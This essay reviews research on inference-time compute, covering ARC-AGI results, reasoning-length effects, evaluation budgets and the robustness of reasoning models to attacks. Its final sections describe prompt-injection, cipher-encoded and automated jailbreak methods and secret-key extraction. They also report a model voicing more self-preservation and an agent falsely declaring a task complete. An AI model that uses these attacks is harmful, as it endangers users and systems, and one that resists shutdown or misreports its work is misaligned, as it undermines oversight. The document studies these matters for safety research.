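A system that makes unreliable guesses can still give reliable answers if it checks each guess and eventually makes a correct one. When Gemini tried to recall a celebrity's name, it had to check each candidate against facts it might also recall incorrectly. A candidate program can be checked by running it and comparing its output with the example grid. If no program reproduces the grid, the system can detect that it has failed, whereas a network that predicts the answer grid directly always outputs an answer.

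However, a wrong program can fit the examples by chance. If a search tries N wrong programs and each has a probability q of reproducing any one pair, the expected number that reproduce all k pairs is

N × q^k

If the example pairs are independent and a wrong program has a one-in-a-thousand chance of fitting each pair, about 100 out of 100,000 wrong programs would fit a single pair. The expected number that fit three pairs would be only 0.0001.

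Ouellette gave GridCoder 2 a single input-output pair and counted the puzzle as solved if a program reproduced that pair. The fine-tuned network had to predict a grid it had not seen, which is a harder test and the one ARC-AGI uses. The 80% score therefore probably overstates how often GridCoder 2 found the actual rule.

To shift a picture to the right, a program normally has to blank out the leftmost column. In one solution, GridCoder 2 skipped that step on a grid where the column was already blank. Ouellette presents this as a more efficient solution, but the same program would leave stray cells behind on a grid with something in that column. More examples would expose the mistake only if one of them had something in that column. Other shortcuts were sound, such as flipping the grid with one instruction where the training programs had used three.

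### The knowledge built into the language

Ouellette had already decided which operations might be useful, and every test task could be written in GridCoder 2's language, so the search only had to find the right arrangement of operations.

On real puzzles, this choice became the main limit. Ouellette expanded the language to 45 operations, added six training tasks and tried the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2's public training set. The language could express at most 18 of them, largely because it had no way to pick out an object in a grid. GridCoder 2 solved 15 of the 18, while the network without search solved 5, so search generalized well within the language. But it could not solve puzzles outside the language, and the 15 it solved were only 1.5% of the whole set.

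A general programming language removes that limit but makes the search much larger. Ouellette also tested an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly revises programs. With GPT-4.1 mini writing Python, the system solved all ten puzzles that required a shift to the left and none of the others. On the task that combined painting with a shift, it found the painting step immediately but never found the shift. GPT-4.1 mini is an old, small model, and stronger ones have since made this approach far more successful.

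Program search can also work without a trained network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a system that evolves programs with the help of hand-written pattern detectors. Much of its competence came from the people who chose the patterns. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each.

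### Training that starts after the puzzle arrives

Test-time fine-tuning blurs the distinction between training-time and inference-time compute. It uses compute to solve one particular puzzle, but it also stores what the model learns in the weights, though only until the next puzzle.

Ouellette's low score for the method seems to conflict with its success in ARC Prize contests. He tested a version based on Omni-ARC, which came second in 2024, but discarded the language model's pretraining. He also removed data augmentations (extra training examples made by flipping or rotating existing ones) that could recreate the test tasks. He then put these parts back to find out what each contributed.

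| Pretrained weights | Full augmentation | Test-time fine-tuning | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 90% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 50% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 36% |
| No | No | Yes | 10% |

Augmentation helped partly by making the test less new. Mirroring both grids in a shift to the right produces an example of a shift to the left. When augmentation was added to the network without pretraining, accuracy on the left-shift test task rose from 0% to 90%.

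Ouellette concludes that test-time fine-tuning mainly brings out knowledge the model already has, and finds no substantial evidence that it teaches new tasks. The importance of pretraining supports this conclusion. But fine-tuning raised the pretrained model's accuracy from 0% to 90% on a task that combined painting with a diagonal shift. Pretraining may have supplied the answer in a form the model could use only after fine-tuning, or made the model better at learning from three examples. We can't determine which from this experiment, because nobody controlled what the model saw in pretraining.

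CompressARC, which ARC Prize describes, is a counterexample to the strongest version of Ouellette's conclusion. The network has only 76,000 weights. For each puzzle, it starts from random values and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes to find the shortest description of its grids. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. It had no earlier training to recall, although its design favours certain kinds of rule.

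Such systems are hard to classify only by when they learn. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on the public training puzzles and the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. The model did all its learning at test time, but mostly from an ordinary training set. Vakde points out that every concept in the evaluation puzzles appears in that set.

### From direct answers to ARC-AGI-2

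Models that answered directly did very badly on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, while a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about 76% at the end of that year. In its most expensive setting, o3 cost roughly $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 cost about $12 per puzzle, largely because it made fewer attempts in parallel.

ARC-AGI-2 was harder for reasoning models. These are ARC Prize's figures from December 2025:

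| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, the contest winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement loop | 54% | $31 |

NVARC combined test-time training with large amounts of synthetic data. Poetiq used a refinement loop, which generates a candidate solution, checks it and uses the result to write a better one. This added 23 percentage points to Gemini's score without changing the model's weights, at 38 times the cost.

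A year later, four contest teams passed the 85% target on the private puzzles, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Contest systems have to run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four modest graphics processors for twelve hours. Several copies of an open language model write and test programs separately, and another stage inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices in design, inference and training. One submission used weights trained further with RL.

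### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid pairs with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid and a list of legal actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it, whereas here the player has to discover that information by acting. Scores compare the number of actions the player takes with the number people needed on their first attempt, and 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

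The best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it was released. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top score on hidden games in July was 7.78%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the Standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It reached 99.9% with a provider adapter, which preserves its earlier reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of the whole test at about $26,000 in the Standard setup and $19,000 with the adapter. In the Standard setup, the model cost less when it reasoned more, because it finished in fewer actions.

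Faisal gives the scores for December:

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The large gaps between setups are another example of how keeping a record of the current state helps on long problems. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported this in July. The two settings retained GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensed long conversations.

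Zeng and colleagues built Schema, software that has a model write the rules of each game as a program, test that program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. A wrong rule usually contradicts some earlier move, so the history serves the same purpose as the example pairs in the older puzzles. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% in the official setup and 95.35% with Schema, using the same weights. The comparison somewhat favours Schema, because the researchers used more reasoning to rerun games that scored below 80% and kept the better result.

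### New rules or familiar ones

A private test set stops a model from memorising the exact answers, but its puzzles can still resemble those in training. By the end of 2025, ARC Prize suspected that models were benefiting from this similarity. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct ARC colour codes, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. Its training data must have included a good deal of ARC material. ARC Prize could not tell whether this was deliberate or how much it had raised the scores. Ouellette's augmentation results show that the effect can be large: mirroring training examples turned one of his unseen tasks into a familiar one.

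ARC-AGI-3 is a better test because it changes the format. Models that could solve many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles scored almost nothing on the new games, which at first supported the sceptical view. But Schema's results suggest that much of this failure came from how the models were run. GPT-5.6 Sol's weights already contained most of the ability it needed for the public games, including how to write and correct a program for rules it had not been told. This ability is hard to explain as recall of similar puzzles.

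Schema's result is still not evidence that a model would have found this way of working on its own, because people designed Schema for ARC-AGI-3 with the public games available to study, much as Ouellette chose the operations for his language. GPT-6 Astra needed less help. According to ARC Prize, it turned the games' mechanics into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. Without knowing what OpenAI trained it on, we can't tell whether it learned this from similar games or from programming and mathematics more generally. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. The first scores should be more informative than later ones, because developers will have had little time to train on similar tasks or build software for them.

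## Inference budgets larger than those a model was trained or tested on

On the ARC puzzles, using more computation per puzzle usually raised scores. But developers test only some budgets, and a user can later let a model write for longer, or attempt a problem more times, than the developers did. The larger budget is then itself a distribution shift, even when the question is familiar. A model that normally writes 5,000 tokens before answering may have to continue from 50,000 tokens of its own text, a situation that few of its training examples resembled. A similar shift occurred when the early maze networks ran for many more iterations than in training, and their accuracy collapsed.

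Extra inference compute can extend a single chain of thought (sequential reasoning) or generate several answers, from which a vote or a checker selects one (repeated sampling).

### How far repeated attempts can go

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

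1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 5%, ten attempts include a correct answer 40% of the time, and 100 attempts do so 99% of the time.

This prediction is too high when failures have a common cause. Suppose the model succeeds on 10% of its attempts at half the problems and always makes the same mistake on the rest, so its average success rate is 5%. A hundred attempts at each problem would solve only about half the problems, and a million would solve no more than half.

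The formula also counts a success whenever a correct answer appears, but a user still has to find it. Suppose 5% of attempts are correct and 1% contain a persuasive error that the checker scores above any correct answer. If the checker scores all other wrong answers below the correct ones, it picks a correct answer with probability

0.99^N − 0.94^N

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds and none contains a persuasive error is 37% for 10 attempts, 58% for 30 and 36% for 100. Hariri and colleagues note that earlier studies found this kind of rise and fall with learned scoring programs.

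A model's own probabilities can also be a poor way to check its answers. Beam search keeps only the most probable unfinished answers at each stage. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested it with eight open models on mathematics and science questions. Keeping more unfinished answers either lowered accuracy or did not improve it.

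### Forcing a model to keep thinking

In *s1*, an early experiment with sequential reasoning, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. They then lengthened its chains of thought with a method they call budget forcing. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the software prevents it and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", and adding "Wait" led it to recount and find three.

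Budget forcing raised accuracy on AIME24, the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, from 50% to 57%. The comparison is matched because the weights stayed the same, but with 30 problems the gain amounts to two more correct answers. Fine-tuning had made a larger difference, raising accuracy from 26.7% to 50%. Accuracy levelled off when the software prevented the model from ending its reasoning six times, and doing so too often could send the model into repetitive loops. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes the same pattern, with accuracy first rising with length and then falling as the output becomes repetitive.

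That paper also notes that shorter answers are more accurate on average. Length need not be the cause, because models write more on harder problems. Agarwal and colleagues reduced this problem by using only questions on which a model had produced both short and long chains of thought. These are the percentages of correct answers for three of their models:

| Model | Easy, short | Easy, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
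|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 72 | 61 | 48 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92 | 85 | 48 | 53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75 | 63 | 22 | 45 |

They attribute the differences between models to the RL methods used in training. But even on a single question, a long chain may be a result of failure rather than its cause. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that a model that starts badly writes more because it is trying to correct its mistakes. An experimenter has to set the chain's length to test whether length itself causes failure.

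### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models for a particular amount of reasoning in one condition. In the other, they let the model decide how much to reason and compared its shorter attempts with its longer ones.

In one task from "Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute", models read that they have an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probabilities, and must say how many fruits they have. The answer is always two. With little or no reasoning, every model was almost always right. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy also fell with longer reasoning, from 70% to 30% on questions with five irrelevant statements, but only when it chose how long to reason.

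The kind of failure depended on the model and the task:

| Task | What happened with longer reasoning | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects among irrelevant numbers or code | The model worked the irrelevant details into its answer | Mainly Claude models, and DeepSeek-R1 with irrelevant numbers |
| Easy questions worded like famous paradoxes | The model treated the question as the difficult one it resembled | OpenAI's o-series |
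| Predicting students' grades | The model moved from sensible predictors to misleading ones | Several models, though examples in the prompt largely corrected it |
| Logic puzzles with many linked clues | The model lost track of the deductions | Most models, when they set their own length |
| Questions about being shut down or replaced | The model expressed more wish to preserve itself | Claude Sonnet 4 |

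On the logic puzzles, asking for more reasoning raised accuracy for several models. When the models chose how long to reason, their longest attempts were the least accurate, but the length probably didn't cause the errors. On the counting task, Opus 4 got worse with longer reasoning both when asked for it and when it chose the length itself, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning did harm.

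Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, so the results do not show how common such failures are in ordinary use. On standard sets of arithmetic problems, accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer.

### Thinking longer about facts

Longer reasoning also does little to improve accuracy on questions that depend on a single remembered fact. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions without access to outside sources. OpenAI's o4-mini generated more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest effort setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5's accuracy rose a few points on one set between low and medium effort and did not improve further at high effort.

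Wrong answers often became more common when models reasoned for longer. On one set of questions, the share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini as its reasoning grew from about 300 tokens to 3,300, and by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b. Of the questions that gpt-oss-20b newly got wrong, it had declined to answer 95% at the lower reasoning setting. In one chain of thought, it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" after inventing supporting details.

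Two models made fewer errors when they thought for longer, mostly because they more often declined to answer. Raising the budget therefore changes how often a model guesses, with some models guessing less and others more.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng also argue that there is a limit to how much reasoning can help, because reasoning alone cannot supply an arbitrary fact that is missing from both the weights and the prompt. Thinking can still help a model recall a stored fact, as Calderon and colleagues found with GPT-5, but once the model has recalled what it can, more thinking mostly adds guesses.

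### What training has to supply

*Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2025) analyzes when extra steps help, using a case simple enough to solve exactly. A one-layer transformer reads input-output pairs and estimates the hidden coefficients that connect them. It learns to do this in one step, but at test time it takes k steps, feeding each estimate back in to improve the next.

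The inputs can vary in several directions, which the researchers compare to the skills a task requires. Take one direction, and let λ be how much the test inputs vary in it and g how much variation the training prepared the model for. In the simplest case, with many examples in the prompt, their update rule gives

error after k steps = starting error × (1 − λ/g)^k

If λ is 1 and g is 1.25, each step leaves a fifth of the error, and less than 1% remains after three steps. If the training inputs rarely varied in this direction and g is 0.4, each step overshoots the right value and makes the error 1.5 times as large. After ten steps, the error is about 58 times its starting size. Because of differences in the training data, the same procedure run for the same number of steps can therefore solve one task and fail badly on another.

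When the training and test tasks match, extra steps keep reducing the error, although some tasks need more of them. The researchers measure a task's hardness H as the total variation in its inputs divided by the variation in the weakest direction. With n examples in each training prompt, every extra step divides their bound on the average squared error by

(1 + n/(1 + H))²

With 20 examples, that is a factor of 9 if H is 9 but 1.44 if H is 99. In this theory, the best training data for long reasoning are varied, relevant to the test and hard, because such data also prepare the model for the weak directions. Experiments with a GPT-2 network agreed with the theory, but the network was estimating coefficients, which is much simpler than reasoning in words, where nobody can measure λ and g.

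### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

The best-known evidence that extra budget stops helping comes from puzzles of increasing size. *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), gave reasoning models up to 64,000 tokens for each of four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks and 1,023 for 10.

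"The Illusion of Thinking" compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near the size at which this happened, the reasoning models began to write less as the puzzles grew, although they had most of their token budget left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt did not help.

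Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, found that Shojaee and colleagues had made a serious error by counting models' answers to unsolvable River Crossing puzzles as failures. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a boat that holds three, and no solution exists for six or more pairs. This error does not account for all the failures, because Claude also failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

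Lawsen also blamed limits on output length. At about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens is enough to list the moves for 12 disks, and Lawsen acknowledges in his corrected reply that most models failed before reaching 9 disks. His revised explanation is that models cut their answers short without being forced to by the limit, since some wrote that they would stop to avoid making the answer too long. When he asked for a program that solves 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. He ran only a few trials, and the models may have memorized a program for such a famous puzzle.

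Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, so each answer was short. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three. Puzzle size was therefore a poor guide to difficulty. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found that no Tower of Hanoi answer reached the 30,000-token limit.

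A forum reply, *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, argues that the Apple study overlooked mundane explanations. Small random errors could be one. As in the looped transformers, uncorrected errors add up over a long computation. At an error rate of 0.3% per move, a model would complete 31 moves 91% of the time but 1,023 moves only 5% of the time. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that accuracy on a version of the puzzle with shuffled disk labels is consistent with this kind of explanation. However, a constant error rate does not explain why Claude sometimes went wrong within 50 moves on 12 disks when it had got through more than 100 on 10 disks, and random errors do not explain why models wrote less on larger puzzles.

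Newer models still have this problem when they work without tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested recent Sol and Opus models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on problems with a controlled number of steps. At 127 steps, each model got 3 of 100 right, and at 255 steps, one model got one right and the other got none. All the requests ran to completion, so the failures were not due to cut-off answers. When a model could write and run code, it got 44 of 50 right. The program carries out every step exactly, so the model only has to find the right procedure.

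### One model at several budgets

Developers now let users set how much a model reasons, but the effect of this setting is hard to predict. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran two models on 161 office and computer tasks at low, medium and high settings. GPT-5.4's scores varied by no more than 3.7 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 23.6 points from low to high, and 21.7 of those came between medium and high. An evaluator who had tried only the two lower settings would have expected almost no further gain. On the interactive visual puzzles in *TuringSpace* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 29.6% and 33.6% at every setting. Stronger models used a larger share of their thinking on the harder puzzles, without thinking more overall.

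The widest comparison is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It measures how much models gain from budgets larger than evaluators usually allow. The models could submit many answers to the same problem, and software summarised their earlier work when it grew too long. The table gives average gains for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

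| Test | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised to | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

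The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. Gains in programming were small partly because the usual token limits were already high, but medical advice did not improve even with hundreds of times more tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting further answers added 25.2 points when the software reported whether each one was correct, and 9.3 when it did not.

These curves cannot show the harm that Gema and colleagues found, because more tokens could never lower a score. A problem counted as solved from the first correct submission, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission, results fell on most tests. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Counting any success makes sense for estimating what an attacker who can check each attempt could achieve, but it overstates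 what someone who needs one dependable answer would get.

### What a test at one budget can establish

Budget limits matter most in tests for dangerous abilities, where a developer may take a low score as evidence that a model is safe to release. AISI estimates a model's time horizon in hacking, the time a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes 80% of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthened the estimate for the best models from about 2 hours to 14. The higher limit also made the past year's trend in time horizons about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

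A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs grows as a power of the time a person needs, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long requires roughly five to ten times as many tokens. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit to track time horizons, because without it the models succeed too often on its existing tasks for AISI to calculate a horizon.

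Forecasting from runs with smaller budgets would help, and some results are regular enough to suggest this is possible. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. But about 8% of the tasks took between 10 million and 50 million tokens to solve, and older models gained less from large budgets. AISI also cites results from METR, another evaluator, that suggest the pattern may not hold for all software tasks. MIRI found that performance eventually levelled off for models from every release period it studied, and that models trained with more compute scored higher at any inference budget.

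Other tests have found little benefit from larger budgets. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger budget made a negligible difference to one model on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending, but that runs that spent more on a test of investigating attacks did not necessarily do better. The paper recommends comparing budgets by applying lower limits to a completed run afterwards, which avoids the noise of separate attempts but cannot show what would have happened beyond the run's original limit.

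Models sometimes stop before they reach their token limit. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), some agents improved substantially once the researchers removed a 5-million-token limit, but 39 of the 60 original runs had ended because the agent declared the task complete. One agent saw only part of a file, ignored a warning that the output had been cut off, and concluded that the file held 49 items when it held millions. It stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens left, so a larger budget would not have changed the result.

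A success at a small inference budget shows that a model can do the task, and someone with a larger budget can reproduce it by stopping at the same point, but a failure does not show that the model would also fail with a larger budget. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack on 0.3% of independent attempts. An evaluator who runs 100 attempts has a 74% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who runs 1,000 and can tell when one works has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

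## Safety rules reasoned about at inference or trained into weights

In the hacking tests, models could do more with extra inference-time compute. Developers hope it can also help models avoid unsafe actions, such as assisting with a crime or obeying instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page. The question is whether safe behavior generalizes better to new situations when a model reasons about a rule than when it has only been trained to comply.

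In refusal training, a developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers, then trains the model to respond the same way. A written policy may determine which answers count as good, but the model is never given the policy and has to infer it from the examples. A model that refuses questions about burglary may have learned not to assist with crimes, or only to refuse when certain words appear. Both rules fit the examples, but they lead to different answers when a request is in a code or language that the examples did not cover. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) found that refusal training made models rely on superficial shortcuts that did not generalize.

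### Teaching the text of the policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method, developed by Melody Guan and colleagues, that teaches a reasoning model the policy itself. It has four steps:

1. The developer trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. The developer puts the relevant part of the policy in the prompt with a request. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, then an answer. Another model, which can also read the policy, filters out poor examples.
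3. The developer deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains. To reproduce the chains of thought, the model now has to supply the policy's content from its weights.
4. RL rewards answers that the policy-reading model scores highly.

Training therefore amortises the reading of the policy, but the model still applies the policy afresh to each request.

In OpenAI's example, a user disguised a question by replacing each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, a cipher that Zhao and colleagues also used in their "mirage" experiments. In its chain of thought, the reasoning model o1 decoded the text and found that the user wanted to hide payments from the police. It then recalled the policy on helping people break the law and refused. o1 could take each of these steps without earlier practice at refusing encoded requests, although one example cannot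 show whether it had any.

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that o1 offered a better combination of resisting known attacks and answering harmless requests. OpenAI also reported that o1 generalized strongly to unfamiliar safety scenarios, but did not break this result down by language or encoding.

Later work shows that sound reasoning does not guarantee a safe answer. The models in *ACTR* (2026) recognised the danger of a request while reasoning in English, then gave an unsafe answer in another language. Further training made their answers agree with their reasoning and made the models safer in Swahili, Javanese, Bulgarian and Vietnamese, none of which appeared in the training data.

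Several differences could explain why o1 behaves better than GPT-4o. The o1 model spends more compute on each request, can recall the text of the policy, and learned from different data. Other experiments vary these factors more independently.

### More reasoning about a clear rule

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without training them to resist the attacks in the study. In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore everything between two markers, where an attacker could write almost anything. The attacker succeeded if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as the correct answer plus one.

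Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but at any given strength, the success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some tests the rate rose before it fell, probably because a model with very little compute could not follow the attacker's pattern. Longer reasoning also defeated most attacks that hid instructions in a web page. More compute best explains the mathematics results, because the prompt stated the rule and the models had no extra training.

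Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in smaller open models, using budget forcing to set the length of reasoning. When they raised the limit from 100 tokens to 16,000, the share of unauthorised instructions in its input that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. The model also kept a secret key from an attacker about 80% of the time, up from 60%. Here too, the prompt included instructions for what the model should do.

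The benefit of extra inference-time compute still depends on training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that reasoning improved robustness more in models that were already fairly robust. Its explanation is that a model can follow a safety instruction on an attacked input only if the parts of that input are close enough to its training data. Light fine-tuning on attacked inputs should therefore make each additional reasoning token more useful, much as search seemed to help KataGo more after retraining.

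### More reasoning about an ambiguous rule

Zaremba and colleagues also built an automated attacker that could rewrite a harmful request up to 25 times, learning from each failure. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning by the target model. Often it removed the harmful purpose and left a request for general information, which OpenAI's policy might allow. The grader still counted the attack as a success because it compared the answer with the original harmful request. The policy and the grader used different standards for a violation, and more reasoning by the model could not resolve that difference.

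Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and the policy to the law. More time helps a judge apply a clear law but does not fill the gaps in a vague one. They list four conditions for safe behaviour: the model must distinguish instructions from other text, a suitable policy must exist, the model must know it, and the model must be able to apply it to unfamiliar cases. Their experiments concern only the model's ability to apply the policy.

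Wu and colleagues also saw no improvement on harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them whether it had 100 tokens or 16,000. They suggest ambiguity as the reason, but the model may instead have recalled the policy on harmful requests poorly, since the prompt did not contain it. Another test by Zaremba and colleagues supports the ambiguity explanation. They used clear rules from OpenAI's specification, which the model had presumably learned in training, and more reasoning again made attacks less successful.

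Human attackers found o1-preview harder to beat at higher levels of reasoning, even with realistic policies. Forty people attacked the model without knowing how much it was reasoning. They continued until they had 20 successful attacks at each of five reasoning levels, then tried each attack at the other levels.

| Level of reasoning | Success rate of attacks found at other levels | Average attempts per successful attack |
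|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The success rates are somewhat biased in favour of the higher levels, because level 1 faced attacks that had already beaten a model with more reasoning, while level 5 faced attacks that had beaten only weaker settings. The number of attempts is a fairer measure. It roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest, but with only 20 successes per level, the small differences among the levels in between may be due to chance.

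The blogger thezvi points out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that o1 was tested with known attacks designed for models that do not reason about their policies. New attacks could target the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found one that makes a model think less, and it worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Developers can watch for unusually short reasoning as a sign of this attack.

### Reasoning that an attacker can read

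Wu and colleagues measured these gains under the assumption that the attacker sees only the final answer. Many open models and some companies' models also show their chain of thought. When the researchers scored the reasoning instead of the answer, more compute made the results worse. One 14-billion-parameter model's score for ignoring unauthorised instructions fell from about 90% with 100 tokens to below 20% with 16,000. On harmful requests, robustness fell by 20% to 40%.

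They explain this with the same calculation as for repeated attempts at a problem. If each token has at least a one-in-10,000 chance of revealing something harmful, whatever came before it, the chance that the reasoning does so is at least 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The decline is partly due to the measure itself, because extra text can only add violations.

How much harm unsafe content in a model's reasoning does depends on what the attacker wants. A secret key leaks as soon as it appears in visible reasoning, but a model that considers obeying a hidden instruction and then ignores the instruction may do no harm. Hiding the reasoning is only a partial defence, because a model that uses tools while it thinks can take a harmful action before it answers, and an attacker may be able to get the model to reveal its hidden reasoning.

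### The same weights with thinking on and off

Some models let users turn thinking off. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used this switch to test four sizes of Qwen3 on harmful requests. The table shows the share of final answers that another model judged unsafe.

| Model size | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 47.1% | 52.8% |
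| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Thinking made every model less safe, although the difference for the largest model could be due to chance. A model can use a chain of thought to find a reason to help, for example by assuming that the user has an innocent purpose, as well as a reason to refuse.

Differences in training had a much larger effect than turning thinking on, which changed Qwen3's rate of unsafe answers by at most 9.1 percentage points. Latif and colleagues also tested versions of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. Among copies that had RL applied directly to the same base model, 10.3% of answers were unsafe after training on instruction following, 35.1% after training on mathematics and 55.7% after training on a general mixture.

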